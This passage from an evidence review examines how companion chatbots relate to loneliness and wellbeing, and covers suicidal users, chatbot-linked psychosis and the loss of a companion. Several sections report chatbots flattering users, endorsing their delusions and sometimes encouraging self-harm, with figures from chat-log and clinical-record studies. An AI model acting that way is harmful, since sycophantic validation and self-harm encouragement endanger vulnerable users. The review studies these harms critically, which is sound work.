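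Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no meaningful difference, based on an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter. This conclusion seems too strong. Their coefficients appear to be in points on the seven-point wellbeing scale. Among people with an average number of confidants, those who mainly wanted company scored 0.22 points lower than other users. Even if that figure is exactly right, the confidence interval means the gap among people with one standard deviation fewer confidants could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50 points. The estimate is so imprecise because only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason.

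The link between wellbeing and how intensely people used Character.AI, for any purpose, did depend on how many confidants they had. The table shows the wellbeing predicted by the researchers' model, in points above or below that of a user with average intensity of use and an average number of confidants. "Few" and "light" mean 1 SD below average, and "many" and "intense" mean 1 SD above.

| | Light use | Intense use | Difference |
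|---|---|---|---|
| Few confidants | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| Many confidants | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

Intense users had higher wellbeing than light users, and the gap was larger among people with few confidants. Intense users with few confidants had lower wellbeing than people with many confidants, but much higher wellbeing than light users with few confidants. Stanford HAI reports nearly the opposite, that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor wellbeing.

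Zhang and colleagues point out that having many confidants made less difference among intense users (a gap of 0.80 points) than among light users (1.24 points). They suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit people get from friends. But the gap would also be smaller if chatbots partly made up for having few friends. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that cheerful people are more enthusiastic about their chatbot characters, which would raise their intensity scores.

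In Zhang and colleagues' year-long follow-up, people who used the app intensely ended up slightly less happy than lighter users who had started out equally happy. The app therefore probably did not cause the higher wellbeing of intense users in the earlier survey. The follow-up did not test whether people with few confidants fared differently.

### Is confiding a bad sign?

People who tell someone about their troubles usually feel better and grow closer to that person. But Zhang and colleagues found that among people who used Character.AI mainly for company, wellbeing was 0.30 points lower for each extra standard deviation of comfort with self-disclosure, compared with 0.08 points higher among everyone else.

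The interaction between companionship use and disclosure was clear when the researchers identified companionship users by the main reason they gave for using the chatbot (p = 0.002). It was much weaker and not significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, and by that measure companionship users who disclosed more were no less happy than those who disclosed less. The result therefore depends on a forced choice that about 133 people made from a list of four reasons.

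Disclosure and low wellbeing might go together because people who are suffering have more painful things to tell a chatbot. They might disclose more even if doing so neither helps nor harms them. In the conversations, the most personal messages were often about emotional distress, while less revealing ones covered subjects such as philosophy and work stress. The explanation also fits the follow-up survey, in which self-disclosure at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later.

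Intensity of use showed a similar interaction. Among people who mainly wanted company, intense and light users had almost the same wellbeing, whereas among other users, more intense use went with higher wellbeing. The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was therefore stronger among intense users. This interaction, too, appeared only when the researchers used people's stated main reason for using the chatbot.

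Single users had lower wellbeing than people in relationships, but they used Character.AI less intensely and were slightly less likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. Non-binary users also used it less intensely, but they were 18 percentage points more likely to want company. Zhang and colleagues think people in marginalised groups may look to chatbots for connection they lack elsewhere. However, the study had fewer than 60 non-binary participants, and in the follow-up survey, non-binary users were less likely than women to still be using the app a year later.

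### Seven kinds of companion user

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. This study was also cross-sectional.

People who had longer chatbot sessions were very slightly lonelier, with a correlation of 0.10. After adjustment for personality, human contacts and other characteristics, this link was 0.06 SD and not significant. How often people used a chatbot was not significantly linked to loneliness.

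The analysis also adjusted for problematic use, which could be one way long sessions make people lonelier. Someone might start by chatting for an hour each evening, then lose control of the habit and stop seeing friends. Liu and colleagues estimated this indirect link at about 0.02 SD, so including it would not change the result much. However, 78% of participants usually chatted for less than half an hour at a time, so the survey provides little evidence about people who talk for most of the night.

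Other characteristics had much stronger links with loneliness:

| Characteristic | Difference in loneliness for each extra SD |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.36 SD |
| Human social network | −0.32 SD |
| Problematic chatbot use | +0.17 SD |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 SD |
| Session length | +0.06 SD (not significant) |

These figures show which users were lonely, but not whether chatbots made them lonely. The figures for neuroticism and social network are values of b in the equation above, and neurotic people with few friends are lonelier even if they don't use chatbots. The figure for problematic use is also ambiguous, because lonely people may lose control of their chatbot use more easily.

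Liu and colleagues found one interaction, between session length and how strongly people were drawn to spending time with someone close to them. Among people who were strongly drawn to this, each extra standard deviation of session length was associated with about 0.11 SD more loneliness. Among the others, there was almost no association. This fits the idea that chatbot time does the most harm when it replaces company a person values. But the result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it came from an exploratory model that the researchers reached by trying many variables and dropping some. It would be worth testing in a new sample.

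The researchers then sorted participants into seven profiles using k-means clustering, which groups people so that each is as close as possible to their group's average. The table shows use and loneliness in standard deviations from the whole sample's average.

| Profile | Share | Session length | Problematic use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | +0.19 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
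| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | +0.68 | +0.75 | −0.24 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | −0.27 | +0.59 | +0.68 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.31 | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | −0.52 | +0.14 | +0.70 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.01 |

The fulfilled dependent users, about 74 people, appear to benefit. They had the longest sessions and felt strongly about their chatbots, but they also had adequate human company and said chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. The lonely moderate users, about 55 people, seem to be more at risk. They had about as much problematic use but saw little of other people and preferred chatbots to human company.

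Liu and colleagues present these two profiles as similar patterns of use with very different outcomes, but the fulfilled users' sessions were almost 1 SD longer. The researchers also chose loneliness as one of the characteristics for building the profiles, so calling it an outcome is misleading. A fulfilled user may have had good friends before opening the app, and a lonely moderate user may be less lonely than a year earlier.

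The profiles also overlap. A silhouette score measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so the typical participant fitted a neighbouring profile about as well as their own. The profiles are useful for describing the variety among users, but they are not a sound basis for advising a particular person.

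Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, sorted 1,090 Chinese adults into five profiles by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 people who relied on it most for emotional support and company had the lowest average wellbeing, at 1.73, and those who got little support of any kind from AI had the highest, at 3.60. Zhang and colleagues' results on companionship point in the same direction.

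But the gap is suspiciously large. At about three standard deviations, it is far larger than any other difference among chatbot users in these surveys. Oddly, the people who relied on AI for comfort also reported the least need for support and the least effort to seek it. Answers scored in the wrong direction could produce this pattern, as could people who ticked the same side of every scale. Wang-Sun and colleagues did not test the association statistically and describe it only as an indication.

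### Attachment style

Attachment style is a person's usual way of relating to people they depend on. Anxiously attached people fear being abandoned and want frequent reassurance. Avoidantly attached people are uncomfortable relying on anyone. Either style could plausibly make a chatbot more helpful or more harmful. A woman who panics when her boyfriend doesn't reply might calm down by talking to a chatbot, or come to need its reassurance every hour. An avoidant man might practise being open with a chatbot, or use it to avoid ever being open with a person.

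In the first version of their paper on a four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues reported, from an exploratory analysis, that people with stronger attachment tendencies ended the month lonelier. This is better evidence than a single survey because the researchers measured loneliness at the start and the end. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so people with those tendencies might have become lonelier even without it. To find out whether a chatbot affects anxious, avoidant and secure people differently, researchers would have to measure attachment style and then randomly assign people to a chatbot or to something else.

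### Recent loss and long-standing loneliness

A man whose wife died two months ago and a man who has had no close friends for 20 years might get the same score on a loneliness questionnaire, but they may need different things from a chatbot. The widower might want company during the worst evenings, when friends have gone home. The other man might need to learn how to make friends, and a chatbot could either help him do that or make his situation easier to put up with.

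The closest repeated-measures evidence comes from Folk and Dunn's year of surveys. Hedrih reports that participants did not use chatbots more after a breakup. This suggests that most people don't respond to a breakup with months of chatbot use, but it doesn't show whether people who do so recover faster or more slowly than others.

Researchers could easily mistake natural recovery for a benefit of chatbots when they study people who have recently lost someone. Suppose a recent widower and a man who has long been lonely both score 24 out of 32 for loneliness, then talk to a chatbot for six months. The widower's score falls to 18 as his grief eases, and the other man's stays at 24. The chatbot would seem to help after a recent loss but not with long-standing loneliness, even if it had no effect on either man. To test this fairly, researchers would have to ask participants how long they had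 been lonely, then compare people with and without a chatbot in both the recent and long-standing groups.

### Rehearsing human contact or replacing it

The evidence is stronger on how people use a chatbot, because researchers can assign uses at random. In Dunn and colleagues' experiment, rehearsing with a chatbot encouraged people to have real conversations. In Fréget and colleagues' French experiment, daily personal conversations with an AI left people lonelier.

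The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Dunn and colleagues studied one conversation, while Fréget and colleagues studied a month of daily use. Neither selected participants for being lonely, and a very lonely person may have nobody to rehearse a conversation for. Encouraging users to contact people also doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggested this to students, reduced their loneliness very little, if at all.

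Few people seem to start using companion chatbots to practice social skills. About 7% of Liu and colleagues' participants started partly to improve their social skills, compared with about 12% for companionship and 31% out of curiosity about the technology. Some users report becoming more confident with people and others report withdrawing, but both groups were judging the chatbot's effect for themselves.

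The same person can use a chatbot both to rehearse conversations with people and to replace them. Of the 331 people still using chatbots in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, 153 described more than one kind of use in the first survey, and 180 did so a year later. A shy student might practise asking a classmate to lunch with a chatbot, then turn to it for company after the classmate says no.

The most useful trial would randomly assign lonely people who already use a companion chatbot either to practise contacting others by rehearsing with it or to chat as usual. Researchers would then count how often each group saw other people over the next six months. If the practice helps, the first group should see other people more often, and their loneliness should fall later, once those meetings have had time to turn into friendships.

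### Teenagers

Teenagers are probably among the heaviest users of companion chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. These figures don't show how lonely the users were or whether chatbot use helped or harmed them. The Character.AI surveys and Liu and colleagues' survey included only adults.

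The closest trial evidence for teenagers comes from college students, and the results conflict. A chatbot did no better than a journal at UBC, but Replika seemed to help severely lonely students in China. Applying either result to a 14-year-old would be risky. Most teenagers see people their own age at school every day, so a chatbot could displace more company than it would for an isolated adult. Teenagers are also still learning how to settle an argument or recover from a rejection, and a companion that never argues or leaves gives them little practice. But a teenager who is bullied by classmates may have nobody else to talk to.

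Schools are a good place to study this because researchers can survey whole classes every term. They could ask every pupil to name their friends, which would show who was losing friends without relying on lonely pupils' own accounts. They could then check whether pupils who started using a companion chatbot lost friends afterwards, had already been losing them, or made new ones.

### Evidence for each characteristic

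Only two of the findings below come from randomised experiments, and both concern what people did with a chatbot rather than their personal characteristics.

| Characteristic | Direction found | Design | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few confidants | More likely to want company from a chatbot; no clear difference in how companionship use relates to wellbeing | Single survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Mixed: Chen and colleagues found the largest advantage for older users with few contacts |
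| Confiding a lot, among people who mainly want company | Lower wellbeing | Single survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Not confirmed by a second measure of companionship in the same study |
| Neuroticism | Lonelier, but no test of whether chatbots affect neurotic people differently | Single survey (Liu and colleagues) | The link with loneliness is well established; a different effect of chatbots is not |
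| Problematic use | Lonelier | Single survey (Liu and colleagues) | Chen and colleagues found a similar link for emotional dependence; direction of cause unknown |
| Gender | Loneliness linked more closely to use for company among men, depression among women | Single survey (Lai and colleagues) | One study, with no measure of benefit |
| Stronger attachment tendencies | Lonelier after a month | Exploratory analysis of a four-week trial (Fang and colleagues) | Not established |
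| Recent breakup | Less connected later, but no more chatbot use | Four surveys over a year (Folk and Dunn) | One study, with no test of benefit |
| Rehearsing a difficult conversation | More likely to have the real conversation | Randomised experiment (Dunn and colleagues) | One study, not of lonely people |
| Daily personal conversation | Lonelier, with less time spent with others | Randomised experiment over 28 days (Fréget and colleagues) | One large study of adults in general |
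| Being a teenager | Use is common; effect on loneliness unclear | Survey of use only | Not established |

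## What is known about users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe social difficulties?

Chatbot trials often exclude people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and few specifically recruit autistic people or people with severe social anxiety. Most of the evidence on these groups therefore comes from users' accounts, hospital records and saved conversations. Some suicidal users believe a chatbot kept them alive, but chatbots have also sometimes encouraged suicidal or delusional thinking. Nobody knows how often either happens, or whether months of use leave most people in these groups better or worse off.

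### Thirty students who credited Replika

The best evidence that a companion chatbot can help suicidal users comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). In late 2021, the researchers emailed people on a list of Replika users and surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month. Nine in ten were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely.

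The survey included 13 open questions on subjects such as the students' lives and what Replika had done for them. Thirty students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". The paper's summary describes this as halting suicidal ideation, but someone can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts.

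The 3% is a share of all the students, and the survey did not establish how many had ever been suicidal, so the rate of benefit among suicidal students is unknown. If 100 had been suicidal, Replika would have helped 30% of them by their own account, but if 300 had been, it would have helped 10%. Some students may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But the survey would have missed any student who had died, or who had deleted Replika within a month because it made them worse.

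The 30 students could not know what they would have done without Replika. Many suicidal crises pass, so a student who talked to it during one might credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. But Replika may have got some of them through the crisis. Maples and colleagues surveyed them only once, so there is no record of how they fared later.

Replika also had safeguards in 2021 that other companions may lack. Clinical psychologists had written some of its dialogue, and when people used words associated with suicide, depression or abuse, it immediately referred them to a crisis line or similar service. If some of the 30 called that line, the people who answered deserve part of the credit.

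The 30 were no lonelier than the other students, but a larger share of them reported feeling depressed (23% compared with 6%). About 11 said Replika had encouraged their contact with other people, about four said it had replaced some of it, and the rest mentioned neither. This slightly eases the worry that people who rely on a chatbot in a crisis will withdraw from other people.

### When a chatbot fails someone in crisis

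Saved conversations are better evidence of what chatbots do in a crisis because they don't depend on anyone's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to flag suicidal messages, then read every flagged message and confirmed 69.

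The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

These percentages can't be treated as failure rates for chatbots in general, because the researchers selected people who had come to harm, and a few of them may have written most of the 69 messages. About four-fifths of the chats were also with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default model by October 2025. Still, the same safeguard can evidently work in one conversation and fail in another.

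Moore and colleagues also cite the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations including suicide, delusions and dependency. A lawsuit can reveal exactly what a chatbot wrote to one person, but it is much less able to show whether that person would have lived without the chatbot. It also provides no evidence about people whom a chatbot dissuaded from suicide.

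The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

One remedy is to have clinicians on call. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* followed 650 users of a mental-health chatbot for 30 days. The system raised an alert if someone reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9, or expressed suicidal thoughts in conversation. In total, 172 people triggered 284 alerts. Clinicians typically first tried to make contact within seven minutes, where the researchers could calculate the delay. They reached only 73 of the 172 people.

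Of those 73 people, 18 had no other mental-health support, so the chatbot led clinicians to some people who might otherwise have had no help. The questionnaire produced 234 of the alerts and conversation only 50, so a companion app that never asks directly about suicidal thoughts may miss many people who would disclose them if asked. These figures don't measure whether reaching people prevented suicide attempts.

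*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow high-risk young people over time and record whether chatbot use delays professional help. Without such studies, the harm is better documented than the benefit, because researchers can read a dangerous reply but have to rely on users' own reports that a chatbot saved their lives. Neither this evidence nor the increase in suicidal language among Replika users on Reddit shows whether regular use changes the number of suicide attempts.

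### How repeated agreement could strengthen a delusion

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, disorganised thinking and delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and sometimes with grandiose delusions. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which chatbot use accompanies new or worsening psychotic symptoms, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that it is not an established diagnosis.

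Most explanations of how chatbots might worsen delusions start from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him. A friend might suggest an innocent explanation or get tired of the subject. A sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, suggests a motive for the neighbours, and keeps discussing it, even at three in the morning. As a result, the man is more certain that he is being watched when he starts the next conversation.

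*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this could happen even to a perfect reasoner, someone who changes each belief by exactly as much as the evidence seems to warrant. A much simpler example with invented numbers gives the idea. The man begins by thinking there is a 10% chance that he is right, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and that on any day it has a 60% chance of giving him a supporting point if he is right and a 40% chance if he is wrong. Each supporting point should then change his odds like this:

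new odds = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)

But the chatbot gives him a supporting point every day, whether or not he is right. He is 86% sure after 10 days and 99.7% sure after 20. His arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly assumes the chatbot would have disagreed if he were wrong.

All of those points could also be true. In the paper's model, restricting a sycophantic chatbot to facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still present only the facts that support the user's view.

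Actual delusions may develop differently. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a person's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's sycophancy and the false statements it sometimes generates. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds lost sleep and social withdrawal, which constant access to a chatbot could worsen. These proposals are still mostly theoretical. Of the seven articles on psychosis in the scoping review, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

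The chat logs are consistent with the theory. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation typically lasted more than twice as long. But people may be more likely to express romantic interest in conversations that already absorb them, so the logs don't establish that such messages prolong conversations.

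*DelusionEval* (2026) found that current models still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals when tested on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals. Long tests matter because a reply that looks harmless alone may be the thirtieth in a row to endorse the same belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk tends to build over days or weeks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) therefore ran 15 models through 30 simulated days of emerging psychosis and found four patterns of response. Because the patients are simulated, these tests show what chatbots write but not how it affects people.

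### What psychiatric records show

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 about patients with a psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as searching for recipes.

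The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms by validating distorted ideas in 18 of the 28 worsening cases. In six, AI had become the focus of the delusion. In only three, the chatbot seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. This suggests that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one, although the researchers worked from clinicians' notes and had no chat logs.

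Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues think that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's life, including chatbot use, when psychosis first appears. Twenty-four of the 28 had already had outpatient treatment and 16 had already stayed in a psychiatric hospital, so a first psychotic episode was not necessarily a first illness.

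The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 whose records the researchers searched. This is not the risk of psychosis from using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of those patients used one, and chatbot use would be missing from the notes if the clinician never asked about it. The paper describes the figure as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but its denominator is all mental-health patients.

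A Danish team found that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients out of nearly 54,000, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is 0.07%, about five times the Vanderbilt figure, but the Danish team also counted other kinds of harm, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Delusions were among the most common problems, and some patients' mania also seemed to have worsened. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes there are many more cases, but acknowledges that greater staff awareness probably explains part of the increase over time in staff notes about chatbot use.

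Some of the Danish patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. This is the most direct evidence of benefit for people with severe mental illness, but it is weak because the notes don't establish whether those patients got better. The evidence of harm is stronger, though it too lacks a comparison with similar patients who didn't use chatbots. Østergaard thinks it is already enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Treating them as risky seems a reasonable precaution for someone who is acutely ill, even without proof that chatbots cause the harm.

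### Why reports of harm can't give a frequency

Single cases can at least show the order of events. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of treatment had brought little improvement, his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions seem to have come before the heavy use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several factors in another patient's deterioration and not the main cause.

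*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners and others. The researchers identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

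Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%. Among the 64 reports that gave a duration, the median was 12 months, so many of these people were long-term users. But the accounts are brief and unverified, and trained raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion. The share of reports mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between those from users and those from other people, so the findings depend heavily on who submitted the report.

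A collection of reports like this doesn't show what share of users are affected. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 2 in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, regardless of whether they use chatbots, then 180,000 ChatGPT users would have one, and many of them would probably discuss their new beliefs with it. A few hundred reports could therefore appear even if chatbots caused no psychosis, but chatbots could also have caused thousands of cases that nobody reported.

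The published totals also overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. The Human Line Project supplied Morrin and colleagues' reports, some of Moore and colleagues' chat logs, and the almost 300 cases mentioned in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert commentary and a literature review among its numbered cases.

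Researchers could estimate the risk by asking everyone who comes to a clinic with a first psychotic episode about their earlier chatbot use, and asking similar people without psychosis the same questions. They would need to find out when the symptoms began, because otherwise they could mistake heavy use caused by the illness for a cause of it.

### What developers' estimates count

Companies can see far more conversations than any hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

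| Signs in conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's definition of unhealthy attachment covers people who seem exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition is closer to problematic use than to the emotional dependence questionnaires measure. Of 900 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 630,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.35 million. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

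OpenAI warns that its system flags some conversations by mistake. When a problem is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose that 300 in every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 240 people in crisis and about 500 who are not. Together they would make up roughly 0.07% of users, which matches OpenAI's estimate, but two-thirds of them would be false alarms. OpenAI's system could also miss people who hide their distress or never mention it.

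Even perfect detection would show only how many users are in trouble, not whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week.

OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%. In difficult conversations, outside clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report whether users' distress or dependence fell as a result.

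Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, are "affective", meaning they involve emotional support, advice or companionship. That is nearly 20 times OpenAI's figure for attachment, but the two companies count different things. Someone who asks for advice after an argument isn't necessarily in crisis or dependent on the chatbot.

### Do chatbots help people practise or help them hide?

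Almost all the long-term evidence on autistic people and people with severe social anxiety is indirect. The closest study is Lu and Guo's five-month trial, in which students in the Replika group ended up less lonely and less socially anxious. But the researchers had selected the students for loneliness, not for an anxiety disorder.

De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. About a third had chosen a companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. He argues that people become attached to companions as they do to other people, and he considers the evidence that benefits carry over into the rest of life the most tentative part of that argument.

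Severe social anxiety gives a particular reason to doubt that practice with a chatbot will carry over to conversations with people. People usually overcome such a fear by facing others and finding that the humiliation they expected doesn't happen. A man who dreads the telephone could use a chatbot to rehearse a call to his doctor, but he knows the chatbot won't laugh at him, so the rehearsal doesn't test what he is afraid of. The rehearsal has helped if he then makes the call, but if he rehearses every evening and never calls, it has become a way to avoid calling, and the relief he feels each time may keep him from noticing.

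Some autistic people have little fear of conversation but find it hard to read tone, timing or facial expressions, and a text chatbot gives them little practice at any of these. However, it may adapt to an unusual way of talking more readily than most people do. That could be a relief to someone who is constantly misunderstood, and worth having even if it never leads to more human contact. Counting only new friendships would leave this benefit out of a study's results.

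The direct evidence of harm is no better. In Morrin and colleagues' collection, 23 of the 185 reports involved someone with a neurodevelopmental diagnosis, such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Of these 23, 21 were among the 95 reports that users wrote themselves. People with these diagnoses may be more vulnerable, use chatbots more, or be more willing to report a bad experience. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient had earlier received help for social anxiety, but one case can't show that the anxiety led him to the chatbot.

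The benefit to socially anxious people has been measured slightly better than the harm, because Lu and Guo's trial at least had a comparison group. Neither has been measured well enough in autistic people to say which is more likely.

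## What happens when a long-term user stops or loses the chatbot?

People who agree to give up AI assistants for two weeks become slightly less lonely on average. When users lose a chatbot because a company or regulator intervened, they often describe grief, and language suggesting anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts becomes more common in their forums.

The volunteers mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and had agreed to a temporary, paid break, whereas the people who lost a chatbot had no choice and often didn't know whether it would return. Neither kind of study randomly assigned lonely or depressed people to keep or lose a companion, so researchers can still only infer the risk to them.

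### Two weeks without AI assistants

In a trial from May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues had 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Because both groups had to abstain, their expectations probably differed less than if one group had carried on as usual.

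| Outcome | Effect of 14 days' abstention compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD (not significant) |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No significant change |

The estimated effect on loneliness is small and imprecise. Judging by the p-values, the true reduction could be from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the trial, and from 0.03 to 0.30 SD at the follow-up. These ranges overlap so much that there is no good evidence the benefit grew.

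More contact with people could plausibly explain the benefit. The gap between the groups in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks, and some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for something AI would otherwise have provided. About 42% described better social interactions, about as many described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Participants may also have expected giving up AI to make them more sociable, and made an effort to be.

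It is also unclear whether the benefit outlasted the abstention. At the follow-up, people in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group did, but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared. The lower loneliness could therefore be a lasting effect of the two weeks or come from continuing to use AI less.

The volunteers were far from typical of people who rely on a chatbot for company, and 84% of them used chatbots most often for productivity. Only 1,250 of the 7,900 people screened met all the conditions for taking part, which included agreeing to be paid to stop using chatbots.

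Zhao and colleagues report that the reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. They suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ in other ways, such as being more likely to work alone. An old account does not necessarily mean a long emotional relationship with ChatGPT.

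The paper's main results do not compare participants by starting loneliness or by social use, which would matter most for lonely users. A difference would also have been hard to detect with a trial of this precision. The loneliest tenth of participants would have to respond differently from the rest by about 0.4 SD for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### When Replika changed overnight

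On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

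In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) searched 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Posts containing such phrases rose from 4 before the app update (0.13% of posts) to 63 after it (0.65%).

The share of posts mentioning mental health therefore rose fivefold, but such posts were still rare. At most 63 people wrote them, fewer than 2% of the 3,784 people who posted. Many more users were angry customers, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

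Still, the change probably caused much of the distress. Negative posts increased far more than at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers also read 100 posts on serious mental-health subjects, of which only 34 explicitly mentioned mental-health struggles, but 32 linked such struggles to the change in Replika. The data stop at the end of February, before the company reversed the change, so they don't show whether people recovered when they got their companions back.

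Replika users had kept the app, their account and the companion's name. De Freitas and colleagues argue that they grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that the companion stayed the same, and others read that it became cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original companion.

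| Imagined update | Mourning without a way back (0 to 100) | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

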